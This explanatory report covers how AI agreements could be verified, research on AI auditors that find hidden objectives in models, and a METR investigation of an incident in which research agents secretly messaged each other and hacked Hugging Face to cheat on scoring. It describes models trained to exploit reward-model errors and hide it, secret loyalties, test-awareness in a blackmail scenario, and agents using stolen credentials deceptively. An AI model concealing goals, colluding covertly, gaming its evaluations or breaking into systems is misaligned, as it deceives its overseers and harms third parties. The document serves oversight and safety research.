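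But 1% of that fleet's work is 170 million requests a day, or the full-time use of 2,000 chips. A state that wants to detect smaller violations needs far more checks, and it also needs more if the auditor overlooks some of the violations it reads.

| Share of records in violation | Checks for 99% certainty, perfect auditor | Checks if the auditor recognises 60% of violations |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 460 | 770 |
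| 0.1% | 4,600 | 7,700 |
| 0.01% | 46,000 | 77,000 |

The formula assumes that the taps recorded everything and that the audited state couldn't influence the choice of records. It also assumes that a violation is visible in a single record. If a state divides a forbidden project into thousands of requests that each look innocent, the auditor may read hundreds of them and find nothing wrong. To detect the project, the auditor would have to read related records together.

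The calculation also leaves out false alarms. If the auditor wrongly flagged one lawful record in a thousand, a state that obeyed every rule would face at least one false accusation in about 37% of batches of 460 records. Over 46,000 checks, it could expect 46 false accusations. Cankaya warns that an agreement would quickly collapse if every technical error counted as cheating, and recommends measuring the usual errors beforehand and agreeing on what happens after a mismatch.

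Sampling is more effective because a cheating state wants to remain undetected. A state that breaks the rules in 0.01% of its records has about a 4.5% chance of being caught on a day with 460 checks, and a 99% chance over a hundred such days. That will deter some states, but a government that expects a decisive advantage within a month may take the risk.

Cankaya suggests replacing the air-gapped room with zero-knowledge proofs once they are practical. With a 2024 proof system and a model of 13 billion parameters, 100 chips could prove about 11,000 requests a day. If no proof failed that day, inspectors could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the work differed from what the state had declared. Someone would still have to judge whether the work was lawful.

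### Inspectors in the labs, or fewer secrets

The two countries may not need an AI auditor to verify a simple limit on training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that human inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras in data centres immediately. They wouldn't have to read any code. A ban on all large training runs would be even easier to verify, because any such run would be a violation whatever its code contained.

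Human inspectors could also work throughout the labs, where they might hear of projects that appear in no record. Harack and colleagues expect people to be useful for overall judgement and for following up when an automated test finds something wrong. Microsoft and Huawei already let governments examine sensitive source code in controlled rooms, which provides some precedent. Human inspectors aren't vulnerable to prompt injection, though they may be open to bribery. If an agreement had to start next month, they would be the better choice.

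What an AI inspector remembers matters less if there are few secrets left to protect. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the group wants to slow research, force labs to be more open and spread power among more companies and countries. According to *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, each country first declares its computing infrastructure and everyone stops training new models. After long negotiations, training resumes under "total research transparency". Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* adds that all chips would go to data centres that both countries audit, and that inspectors would watch the few companies that design and make the chips.

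Under the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, the public would see almost all algorithms, code and experiments immediately. Anyone could then read the reward code and check whether it takes a model's chain of thought as input. The plan argues that thousands of outside readers are harder to outwit than a small team of government auditors, because a cheat could hardly predict what so many people would look for. Labs would also have little reason to develop a risky method, such as one that makes a model's reasoning unreadable, if their competitors would see it at once.

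If the two countries accepted all this, most of the reasons to use a forgetful auditor would disappear. But weights, activations, some training data and some training settings would stay secret, in a database that no human could read directly. To learn what a model represents internally, the countries would still need a machine that could read its activations and report its findings without revealing the activations.

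The plan relies partly on limiting all data leaving a research data centre to about one megabyte per second. At one byte per parameter, weights the size of GLM-5.1's could be sent out in under nine days, so the limit alone wouldn't stop a theft. The plan would also auction the capacity and publish a copy of everything sent, which would make a long theft harder to hide. A yes-or-no gate would let out far less information, but it couldn't supply the detailed reports the plan is meant to give the public.

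The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* very roughly estimates that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under total transparency, 47% if researchers worked inside a guarded boundary but could go home, and 14% if nobody inside could leave or send out information. In the middle case, most leaks would come from the researchers, so replacing human auditors with AI ones would help only a little. In the strictest case, AI auditors could spare some people from confinement.

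Total transparency is also politically ambitious. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, a member of METR's staff calls it a very tall order and expects a more limited system built on outside auditing. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement feared that open publication would spread a method for building superintelligence on modest hardware. They preferred to keep research secret and station Chinese officials and researchers permanently in American labs, and Americans in Chinese ones. Someone pointed out in reply that both governments would then know about any such method, and each could use it in secret. An AI auditor that forgot what it had read would at least not pass the method from one government to the other.

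### When better inspection makes agreement harder

In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests. The United States wanted seven. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and each visit was also a chance to spy. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

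Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, uses this episode to argue that improving one part of AI verification can make another part worse. A state that fears spying restricts what inspectors may see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Better analysis removes some of the doubt, but it also reveals more secrets from the same data. The inspected state then restricts access further, while opponents of the agreement in the other country use the remaining doubt to demand more, so a better monitor can make a deal harder to reach.

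Human inspectors have more chances to spy in seven visits than in three. A gated AI auditor partly avoids this problem. If it checks 4,600 records instead of 460 and still gives one answer, the inspecting state gains assurance without learning more secrets. This is true even if the auditor is more capable, as long as the gate and the room stay secure, because anything else it works out stays inside.

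In the MIRI design, hashes leave the data centre all day, in addition to the answer. Unless the taps pad the stream, the number of hashes will roughly follow the traffic, so the inspecting state could learn when a data centre is busy and when work stops. Daley warns that even a series of bare compliance reports can reveal the timing of a lab's experiments when an analyst combines them with satellite images and hiring data. Adding dummy hashes to keep the rate constant would hide when the data centre is busy, but would make the taps more complicated.

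As AI improves, it can also extract more from stored records. Cankaya wants future software to be able to re-examine old records, because a state that cheats would then have to evade programs that don't exist yet. An honest state, however, would have to keep its secrets on file for auditors more capable than any it has tested.

The cycle also starts again as soon as the auditor reports a violation. The accused state will deny it and the other will want to see the evidence, but a one-bit answer contains none. A second sealed audit could settle some disputes, but not the question of how much doubt a government should accept. Some politicians may be satisfied with a system that reliably catches violations that affect 1% of records, others will insist on 0.01%, and a few will deliberately ask for a figure the system can't reach.

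### Who would run the inspector

*Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) examines who carries out arms control inspections. Its data cover 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements, dated from 1959 to 2015.

| | Parties inspect each other | Body set up by the treaty | Outside body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-party agreements (61 mechanisms) | 95% | 5% for both kinds of body together | |
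| Larger agreements (38 mechanisms) | 53% | 26% | 21% |

Judging by this record, the United States and China would probably inspect each other. The MIRI design suits this because each state brings its own computers and could run its own copy of an agreed auditor model. Both countries would share the model file and the rules, but neither would have to rely on a machine the other controlled.

A state can demand a challenge inspection when it suspects a violation. International bodies carry out 9 of the 13 challenge inspections in the data, although they run only 21% of all the mechanisms. States may find an accusation easier to accept from such a body than from a rival. But 13 cases is a small sample, and most of these bodies belong to larger agreements, so the type of agreement may explain the difference. Still, the two countries could run the routine checks themselves and ask an international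 body to conduct the second audit in a dispute.

In the same data, institutional inspectors get access to wider areas, while states that inspect each other tend to look at particular items in depth. An AI auditor that could read a data centre's entire record would therefore have broader access than rival states have usually granted each other. Chennery and colleagues recommend starting with bilateral oversight of labs by governments and building an international inspectorate for the long term. Baker and colleagues expect an outside body to be easier to trust, but slower to set up and without a major state's intelligence services. As a compromise, they suggest a national inspection office that hires people from other countries.

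The auditor's location also matters, because the inspecting state may want to hide its exact tests so that the other side can't prepare for them. In the MIRI design, the tests run on the audited state's territory, where its soldiers could seize the machines. Harack and colleagues prefer a jointly monitored data centre in a neutral country. Each side might reserve the right to wipe or destroy every memory device in the building if the agreement broke down.

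## AI agents that examine another model's internals

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, two countries would need a tool to read the activations of each other's AI models. Early versions of such a tool already exist, and Anthropic uses one on its own models. Researchers usually test these tools by training a hidden fault into a model and checking whether an auditor finds it, because they then know what the auditor should find.

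### The auditing game of 2025

An early test of this kind used human auditors. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), one group of researchers gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden objective, and four teams who knew nothing about the model's training tried to identify the objective.

The objective involved reward models, AI systems that score a chatbot's answers during training in place of human raters. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They taught the model about all 52 through made-up documents and trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited errors it hadn't been trained to exploit, so it had apparently learned to do whatever reward models score highly rather than just 47 separate habits. The researchers also trained it never to admit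 this.

Three teams found the objective. They could search the model's training data, and once they found the documents about reward models, they could get the whole list. The fourth team had no access to the data and failed. According to Goyal and colleagues, it could only query the model from outside. It therefore lacked the weights too, so it's unclear from the game whether the data or the weights would have helped it more.

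The fastest team needed one researcher for 90 minutes. It used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a tool that splits activations into many features, each of which tends to become active for a particular subject. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with concerning behaviours, looked through the active features and found one for errors in reward models. When Anthropic searched the training data with the same sentence, an ordinary search engine found the relevant documents equally well, so the team's result may not show that SAEs can extract information that a model withholds.

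The SAE was more useful in another case. When the model put chocolate in an omelette, searching the data for the recipe found only other recipes, while the SAE showed that features for reward-model errors were active as the model wrote the recipe. Anthropic advised against drawing strong conclusions from a game with four teams, and noted that there may be no small set of documents that explains a real fault.

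### AuditBench: 56 models with something to hide

A person can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but an AI agent that keeps no memory of earlier rounds can play it thousands of times. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 target models for this purpose and an AI auditor to examine them.

Each target is a version of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, that plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, one target flatters every user, another slightly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third gives Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally.

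The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways. They trained one set of models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and another set on 40,000 invented documents that describe PRISM-4 behaving this way. Many of the models confessed when asked. According to Sheshadri and colleagues' summary of the work, the models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts and those trained on conversations on about 9%.

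The researchers then had another AI system try to extract confessions, rewrote the confessions as harmless replies and trained the models again. In the milder version of this training, the models only learned to imitate the harmless replies. The stronger version, which used a method called KTO, also pushed them away from the original confessions. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways to implant them and two ways to suppress confessions gave 56 models.

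The auditor runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It is told that the target has a hidden behaviour but not which one. It can always chat with the target and change the target's instructions, and in most configurations it also gets one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it must submit ten guesses, and the run succeeds if another language model judges at least one of them correct. The researchers ran each configuration 16 times on every target.

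| Extra tool | What it does | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent can only chat | 35.5% |
| Text completion in batches | The target continues raw text outside any conversation | 58.0% |
| User sampling in batches | The target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling in batches | Someone else writes the first words of the target's reply | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, one prompt at a time | The agent writes every prompt itself | 34.5–35.0% |
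| Petri | Another auditing agent supplies 50 test conversations with summaries | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The tool changes the target's activations to push it towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the batch versions, a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at once and returns all the replies. None of the three best tools examines the target's internals, but they all require control over the raw text, including the marker that opens the user's turn, which ordinary chat services rarely allow. They probably work because the models learned to hide the information while writing as the assistant. Anthropic noticed something similar in 2025, when it had its model write both sides of a conversation and the "user" began asking about reward models.

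Five tools read or change activations: the SAE, the logit lens (which shows which words a middle layer already favours), activation oracles, honesty steering, and a second kind of steering that pushes the target towards confessing. On document-trained models with the milder training, they raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to an average of 46.9%. Excluding honesty steering, the average was about 51%. On conversation-trained models with the milder training, the five tools made almost no difference. On models with the stronger training, the agent's success rate was nearly four percentage points lower with the tools than without them.

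Across all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. Nobody knows which group a real model with a hidden aim would resemble.

These rates don't carry over directly to an audit with a yes-or-no answer. The agent had ten guesses, which made success easier, and every target had a hidden behaviour, so the results don't show how often the agent would report one in a model that has none. But a narrow question tells the auditor what to look for, which may make the audit easier, since the agent often failed to form the right hypothesis.

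The question may have to be very specific, though. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) tested five black-box techniques on models with a secret loyalty to a particular party. None detected the loyalty even once until the auditors knew whom it served. Knowing which situation triggered it was not enough. A regulator would therefore have to ask whether the model secretly serves a named party, and may not know whom to name.

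### Why good evidence doesn't always help

A tool can find the right evidence without helping the agent that uses it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. They measured it by having a language model judge each tool's output separately, then comparing those judgments with the agent's results.

In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never used it. On the behaviours that the batch version reliably revealed, the agent succeeded in only about 15% of runs with the one-prompt version. Much of the benefit of batches therefore came from doing work that the agent would otherwise have had to do itself.

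Tools could also distract the agent. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them, and half of the agents with summaries used their questions to pursue ideas from them, such as self-preservation. Honesty steering was worse, because steered models often claimed to have faults they didn't have.

In other runs, the agent saw the evidence but misread it. One target cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. The SAE showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent only asked general questions about puzzles and code. Another target becomes increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

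When the agent followed a clue, its success rate could rise substantially. One of the document-trained models expresses scepticism about AI regulation, but only when it discusses specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with the SAE, 14 with activation oracles, and 15 with batches of prefilled replies.

A stronger agent than Haiku 4.5 might use all these tools better. But access to everything in an enclave would not help an auditor much if it read the decisive file and then asked about something else.

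The benchmark also contained an unintended fault. Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model scan 11,060 transcripts for behaviours they hadn't implanted. It found that in about a fifth of the transcripts, the target finished its reply and then wrote the user's next message. The researchers traced this to the KTO training data, where on average 11.2% of the pairs presented a user's message as the reply to imitate. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments.

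### Activation oracles: questions about activations

Most tools that read activations produce lists of features or words, which someone still has to interpret. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) instead trained a language model to take activations as input and answer ordinary questions about them.

The oracle starts as a copy of the target model. The researchers run the target on some text, save the activations, and write a question for the oracle that begins with a row of placeholders. At each placeholder they add a saved activation v to the oracle's own activation h, after scaling v to the same length:

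h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The oracle then reads the rest of the question, such as "What is the secret word?", and answers in words.

The oracle trains on about a million examples with known answers. Some concern instructions that the target received, such as to speak like a pirate. Others are yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether it is positive. Most require the oracle to produce the words just before or after the place where the activations came from. Training a model with 8 billion parameters took 10 hours on one H100 chip, and training one with 70 billion took 90 hours on one H200.

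Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on secrets that appear nowhere in the text. In one test, the target was trained to give hints about a word such as "moon" without ever saying it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, while the best earlier method that used internals did so 4% of the time. In another, the target followed a coded instruction and concealed it. The oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier internal method, but a black-box method did better than both. The oracles had been trained on activations from the original models, not from these specially trained versions.

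An oracle's answer may be correct without having come from the activations. The oracle might have reconstructed the nearby text and reasoned from that, which an auditor could do by reading the text. The answer might also come from the oracle's own training, since it is a language model too. Anthropic gives the example of a target that represents several facts about a user but has not inferred that the user is Irish. The oracle could make that inference itself and attribute it to the target.

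Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, designed tests to distinguish between these explanations. They gave a model either a complete puzzle or one with a key fact missing, then made it produce the same words in both cases at the point where they read its activations. The oracle gave the same verdict on whether information was missing in 53 of 54 cases, although the model's situation differed. When they asked about arithmetic problems the model was about to solve, the oracle kept answering 10 or 12, whatever the right answer was. In another test, about half of its free-form answers were too vague to check.

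The researchers also asked the oracle about subjects on which some Chinese models lie. It did as well or better without any activations, presumably because it had already learned the censored facts. Every audit with an oracle could include this control, since an answer that stays the same without the target's activations is not evidence about them. The later conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, still describes the weaknesses as fixable.

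Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, found that oracles built on Qwen models often answer "No" whatever the question is. On a test for sycophancy, one such oracle was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. But the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" separated sycophantic from non-sycophantic cases fairly well, scoring 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. This matters for narrow questions because an output gate that passed on only the oracle's answer would have repeatedly reported "no". The parties should instead agree beforehand on a threshold for the probability.

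*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (Bauer et al., 2026) points out that the oracle's answers give no indication of confidence, and suggests asking the same question several times. In the secret-word test, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. Asking ten times and keeping only words that at least eight answers agreed on raised accuracy to 94.3%, but left an answer in only 19.4% of cases. An audit that used this method would need to allow "cannot tell" as an answer and would often get it. The method also fails when an oracle makes the same mistake every time, as with the arithmetic problems.

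### Natural language autoencoders and the audit of Claude Opus 4.6

An oracle needs a question, and an auditor may not know what to ask. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method that needs none. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two models, both of which start as copies of the target. The verbaliser receives an activation and describes it in a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor sees only this description and tries to recover the activation. Training looks for the pair that minimises

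average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

where h is the activation, V(h) is the description and R turns the description back into an activation. If the reconstructor can recover the activation well, the description must contain much of the information in it. The finished NLAs captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

This formula doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable, so the two models could develop a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both on text summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, then penalised descriptions that strayed too far from normal language. They tested for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

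Anthropic used NLAs in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one such case, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, even before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message. The researchers suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. The NLA's descriptions helped the researchers decide where to look, but the proof came from the records, as it did with the unplanned fault in AuditBench.

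In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's output suggested that the model had already worked out the answer and relied on it. Words about deception appeared in that output only at the point where the model reported its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch rather than planned to deceive. A separate method, which traces how features influence the output, also showed that the model had worked out the answer in advance.

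NLAs may be most useful for detecting whether a model knows it is being tested. In one of Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 had a chance to blackmail an engineer who planned to replace it. It declined, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the NLA's description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, an auditor with black-box access may see only good behaviour.

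Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions at 50 random points in each transcript. They counted a transcript as "aware" if any description referred to a test. More than 5% of transcripts met this criterion in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those the model had never written that it suspected a test. Two of 50 transcripts of real programming work also met it, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

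Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the researchers tested whether their measurements changed with the conditions. Measured awareness rose when they pushed the activations towards the idea of a test and fell when they pushed the other way. Rewriting the tests to look more realistic mostly lowered it too. This is decent evidence that the measure tracks something real, but a score of 20% does not mean that the model believes a test is 20% likely. The measure also missed a good deal of awareness. In the blackmail test, it detected less than the model's written reasoning showed.

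### Checking an NLA's claims

The descriptions contain many false details. For a text about Korean history, one description named a royal chronicle that the text never mentioned. Broad themes are more reliable than names and quotations, and a claim that recurs at neighbouring points in the text is more likely to be true. The reconstructor also helps a little, because deleting a true claim harms the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but this difference is too noisy to show whether a single claim is true. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) objects that users still judge these descriptions mainly by how well the activation can be reconstructed from them.

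These checks concern claims about the text, which anyone can verify by reading it. A claim about what the model was planning is harder to test. One way is to edit the description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. When Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", the NLA's description included this plan before the model began the line. The researchers replaced the rabbit in the description with a mouse, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activations. This steering worked about half the time, and the most common new rhymes were "mouse" and "house". An AI auditor with access to the weights could run the same test.

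Longer training may not make the descriptions more truthful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Chen (2026) studied three families of open models in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* and found that unsupported details increased as the descriptions became more useful. Chen's alternative training method slows this increase.

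Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a judge that rewards true claims and penalises false ones. Using the judge briefly at the end of training made the autoencoders' descriptions more accurate, but using it throughout training made the descriptions vague.

The researchers also compared a model's answers about a text with the information in its activations. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to identify the native language of each essay's writer. It was usually more accurate when given NLA descriptions of its own activations than when given the essays, so the activations contained information that was missing from its direct answers. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better than Qwen from the essays alone. An auditor that is more capable than its target may therefore need less internal access.

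NLAs were less helpful in explaining why a model made a mistake. Bazzani and Mossing showed Qwen thirty questions with the correct answers marked, then one with a wrong answer marked. When the model got the last question wrong, they asked whether the mark had caused the mistake. Neither longer training nor their improvements to the NLA helped answer this. The activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the mark, in which case it is better to remove it and run the model again.

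### The 2025 game again, without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave the model from the 2025 game to an AI auditor built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. With only an NLA and chat access, the auditor could discover that the model was exploiting known errors of reward models. In a typical successful run, it asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and found NLA descriptions that mentioned biases of reward models. The human team without training data had failed to discover the exploitation. An SAE trained on general text didn't reliably help the AI auditor.

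The result depended on which layer the NLA read. An NLA just before the middle of the model worked, but one at two thirds of the depth mentioned only particular habits, never reward models in general. An auditor that read only the later layer could have answered "no" in good faith. The verbaliser also began as a copy of the target, so it may have carried over knowledge of the invented documents. Its output would still show what the target had learned, but it is weaker evidence that the target was using this knowledge when it wrote the recipe.

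Agents that could search only the early training data, which contained the invented documents, found them almost immediately, and the NLA added nothing. Agents that could search all the training data did worse because they expected the cause to be in the later stages and searched mostly there.

### When more data is worth more than deeper access

A regulator that cannot get a model's activations may be able to get more queries or a larger computer instead. A November 2026 study by Goyal and colleagues estimates how well each of these can replace the others. They ran their small neural-network auditors 64 times with every combination of access, data and size. Two of the tasks each used about 1,500 small classifiers as targets, and the lie-detection task used four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters.

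| Task | Deeper access | More data | Larger auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure how differently a classifier treats two groups | Reduces the error by 0.01–0.03 | Reduces it by 0.04–0.10 | Reduces it by 0.02–0.10 |
| Catch a developer who returns the response to a different query | Raises the score by about 0.19 in all | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Helps very little |
| Detect a language model's lies | First layer of activations adds 0.13, later ones 0.01 or less each | Adds 0.17 without activations, 0.06 with them | Adds at most 0.035 |

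The scores in the last two rows run from 0.5 for guessing to 1. The pattern makes sense because a difference in treatment is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, and the auditor mainly needs enough outputs to detect it. But a classifier's "yes" or "no" alone doesn't show which input it belongs to.

When an audit is looking for lies, the regulator and the lab can negotiate over access. A lab that refuses to hand over activations could make up most of the difference by offering thousands of extra transcripts. The regulator also has little reason to insist on every layer of activations, because one layer would be nearly as useful as all of them. However, the benefit of access varies between models. Full access added 0.21 to the score for Mistral's model but only 0.08 for Google's Gemma, whose lies were easier to detect from the text.

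This trade is doubtful for kinds of lie the auditor wasn't trained on. The average score on these was 0.67, but some results were much worse. When models chose a wrong answer because the user seemed to have harmful intentions, auditors with full access and all the data did no better than guessing. Auditors given only the word probabilities did best on these lies. More data usually made auditors with access to activations slightly worse on new kinds of lie, probably because they had adapted too closely to the familiar ones. A regulator should therefore test its auditor on kinds of lie it wasn't trained on before deciding how much access to demand.

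Goyal and colleagues' auditors also couldn't choose the next question in the light of the last answer, as the AuditBench agent can.

### An auditor that is partly the target

In all these experiments, the auditor belongs to the researchers or to the target's developer, and nobody requires it to forget. The experiments use no enclave or output gate, and the researchers read everything the auditor writes. Anthropic's audits of its own models work the same way. These cases show an AI system with deep access to another model, but they do not show how to give an outsider such access safely.

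Activation oracles and NLAs would also be unusually hard to make stateless. An oracle or a verbaliser starts as a copy of the target, so its weights are largely the lab's secret. The enclave would have to destroy it after the audit, rather than just empty its context window, and build a new one for the next lab. Training an NLA for a model with 27 billion parameters took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, and leading models are probably far larger. An NLA's descriptions would also have to stay inside the enclave, because they sometimes quote the text that the target was processing.

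Running an NLA also takes a lot of compute. It writes about 500 tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token in transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the compute needed by averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens. This worked well for detecting invented records, which left signs throughout a passage, but poorly for a secret word that showed up mainly at the start of a reply. A regulator that samples only a few points could miss such a secret.

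To save money, the lab could supply a reader that it has already trained. But then the regulator would depend on a reader from the party it is auditing, and an attestation would show only which reader ran, not whether it leaves things out. The regulator could test the reader by planting a secret in a copy of the target, inside the enclave, and checking whether the reader reports it. Karvonen and colleagues' oracles could read specially trained copies without being retrained themselves, so the regulator could run each test without training a new reader, though it would need a new copy of the target.

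## The Hugging Face investigation: AI reading an AI company's records

In most of these tests, researchers had planted the faults. In August 2026, three outsiders used AI agents to investigate real misconduct, working from OpenAI's records.

The month before, OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to leave one another messages in a shared software store. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and got into its servers. Their main aim was to learn how the exercises were scored so that they could cheat.

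After OpenAI admitted the attack, METR urged AI companies to log all such incidents and allow deeper investigations of the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A day after publishing this proposal, METR reached a voluntary agreement with OpenAI. Goyal and colleagues point out that California's AI safety law didn't even require OpenAI to report the incident, because it defines critical incidents narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk.

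### The terms

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

Both sides had agreed in advance on seven questions covering 26 June to 13 July. Six resembled questions that METR had proposed for such cases. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the exercises had contributed to the misconduct.

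The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full chains of thought and 1.2 million entries from the message board, which made up more than 70,000 messages and files. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for any further data.

They also couldn't query the model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes this model as an internal research prototype. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and told METR that its own researchers had no access either. The investigators had a good part of the company's records on the incident, so they could read what the agents had done. But without even black-box access to the main model, they couldn't test what the agents would do in other circumstances.

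OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the investigation. It removed details of how it had trained and used the prototype. It also limited direct quotations from the chains of thought to thirty, down from over a hundred in METR's private report, and METR paraphrased some of the rest. In return, METR could state at the top of its report whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the text didn't mention, and it stated that OpenAI had not.

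This is much weaker than an output gate, because the audited party decides what to hold back after it has seen the findings. METR also acknowledged that it had worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this had affected its judgement during drafting and redaction. It stood by its conclusions. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, objected to a similar right of redaction in a plan by Anthropic's chief executive. Reserving that right in a first proposal means "you've already lost the game in terms of safety", he told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

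### Four hundred million tokens a minute

OpenAI at first let the investigators process 40 million tokens a minute. It raised the limit to 180 million for the second visit and 400 million for the third. If the transcripts averaged 5 million tokens each (a guess, because OpenAI redacted the figure), reading them all once would take 2 hours and 42 minutes at the first limit and 16 minutes at the last. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 160 years of full-time work.

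Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's public models, did most of the reading. METR ran twelve sweeps over the full set of transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or deleting messages. In each sweep, the model worked through the transcripts in sections, listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of others, sent sub-agents to look through some transcripts, and reported its conclusions. The investigators read these reports and checked some excerpts. For three sweeps, they had too little time to make much use of the latest results.

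The analysis agents made several mistakes. One missed a large amount of data when preparing an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist. During the attack, one agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-looking description. The analysis agent that wrote up the case didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When METR had a different agent review the case, that agent suggested the first write-up might have been too harsh, since the attacking agent had approval from the other agents on the message board.

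METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Sol was also one of the two models in the attack and ran about 5% of the agents. METR saw no sign that Sol had lied in its analysis, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed a lie.

### How the investigators checked the work

The best checks compared one record with another. On the second visit, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts. They picked 100 messages at random from the message board and had an agent look for the transcript in which each was written. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the agent could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then supplied a much fuller set. In a new sample of 100 messages, the agent found a known or likely author for 99.

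An AI auditor in a secure enclave could run the same test if the lab had two records of the same events and couldn't easily alter one to match the other. This would partly solve the problem of incomplete records. In this case both records came from OpenAI, so the test would be better at catching careless omissions than deliberate ones.

The investigators also had an agent estimate when each action had happened, because the transcripts gave times only for the start and end. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating them. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time. OpenAI supplied the true times of another 20 actions, and the estimates for those were right to within a few minutes. But estimates near the start or end of a transcript could be hours off.

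The investigators had no comparable test for the agents' judgements about motives. They read many excerpts themselves, but the excerpts were hard to understand without their context, and the analysis ran to well over a thousand pages. METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors, but that the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without the agents.

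### Transcripts that the agents had falsified

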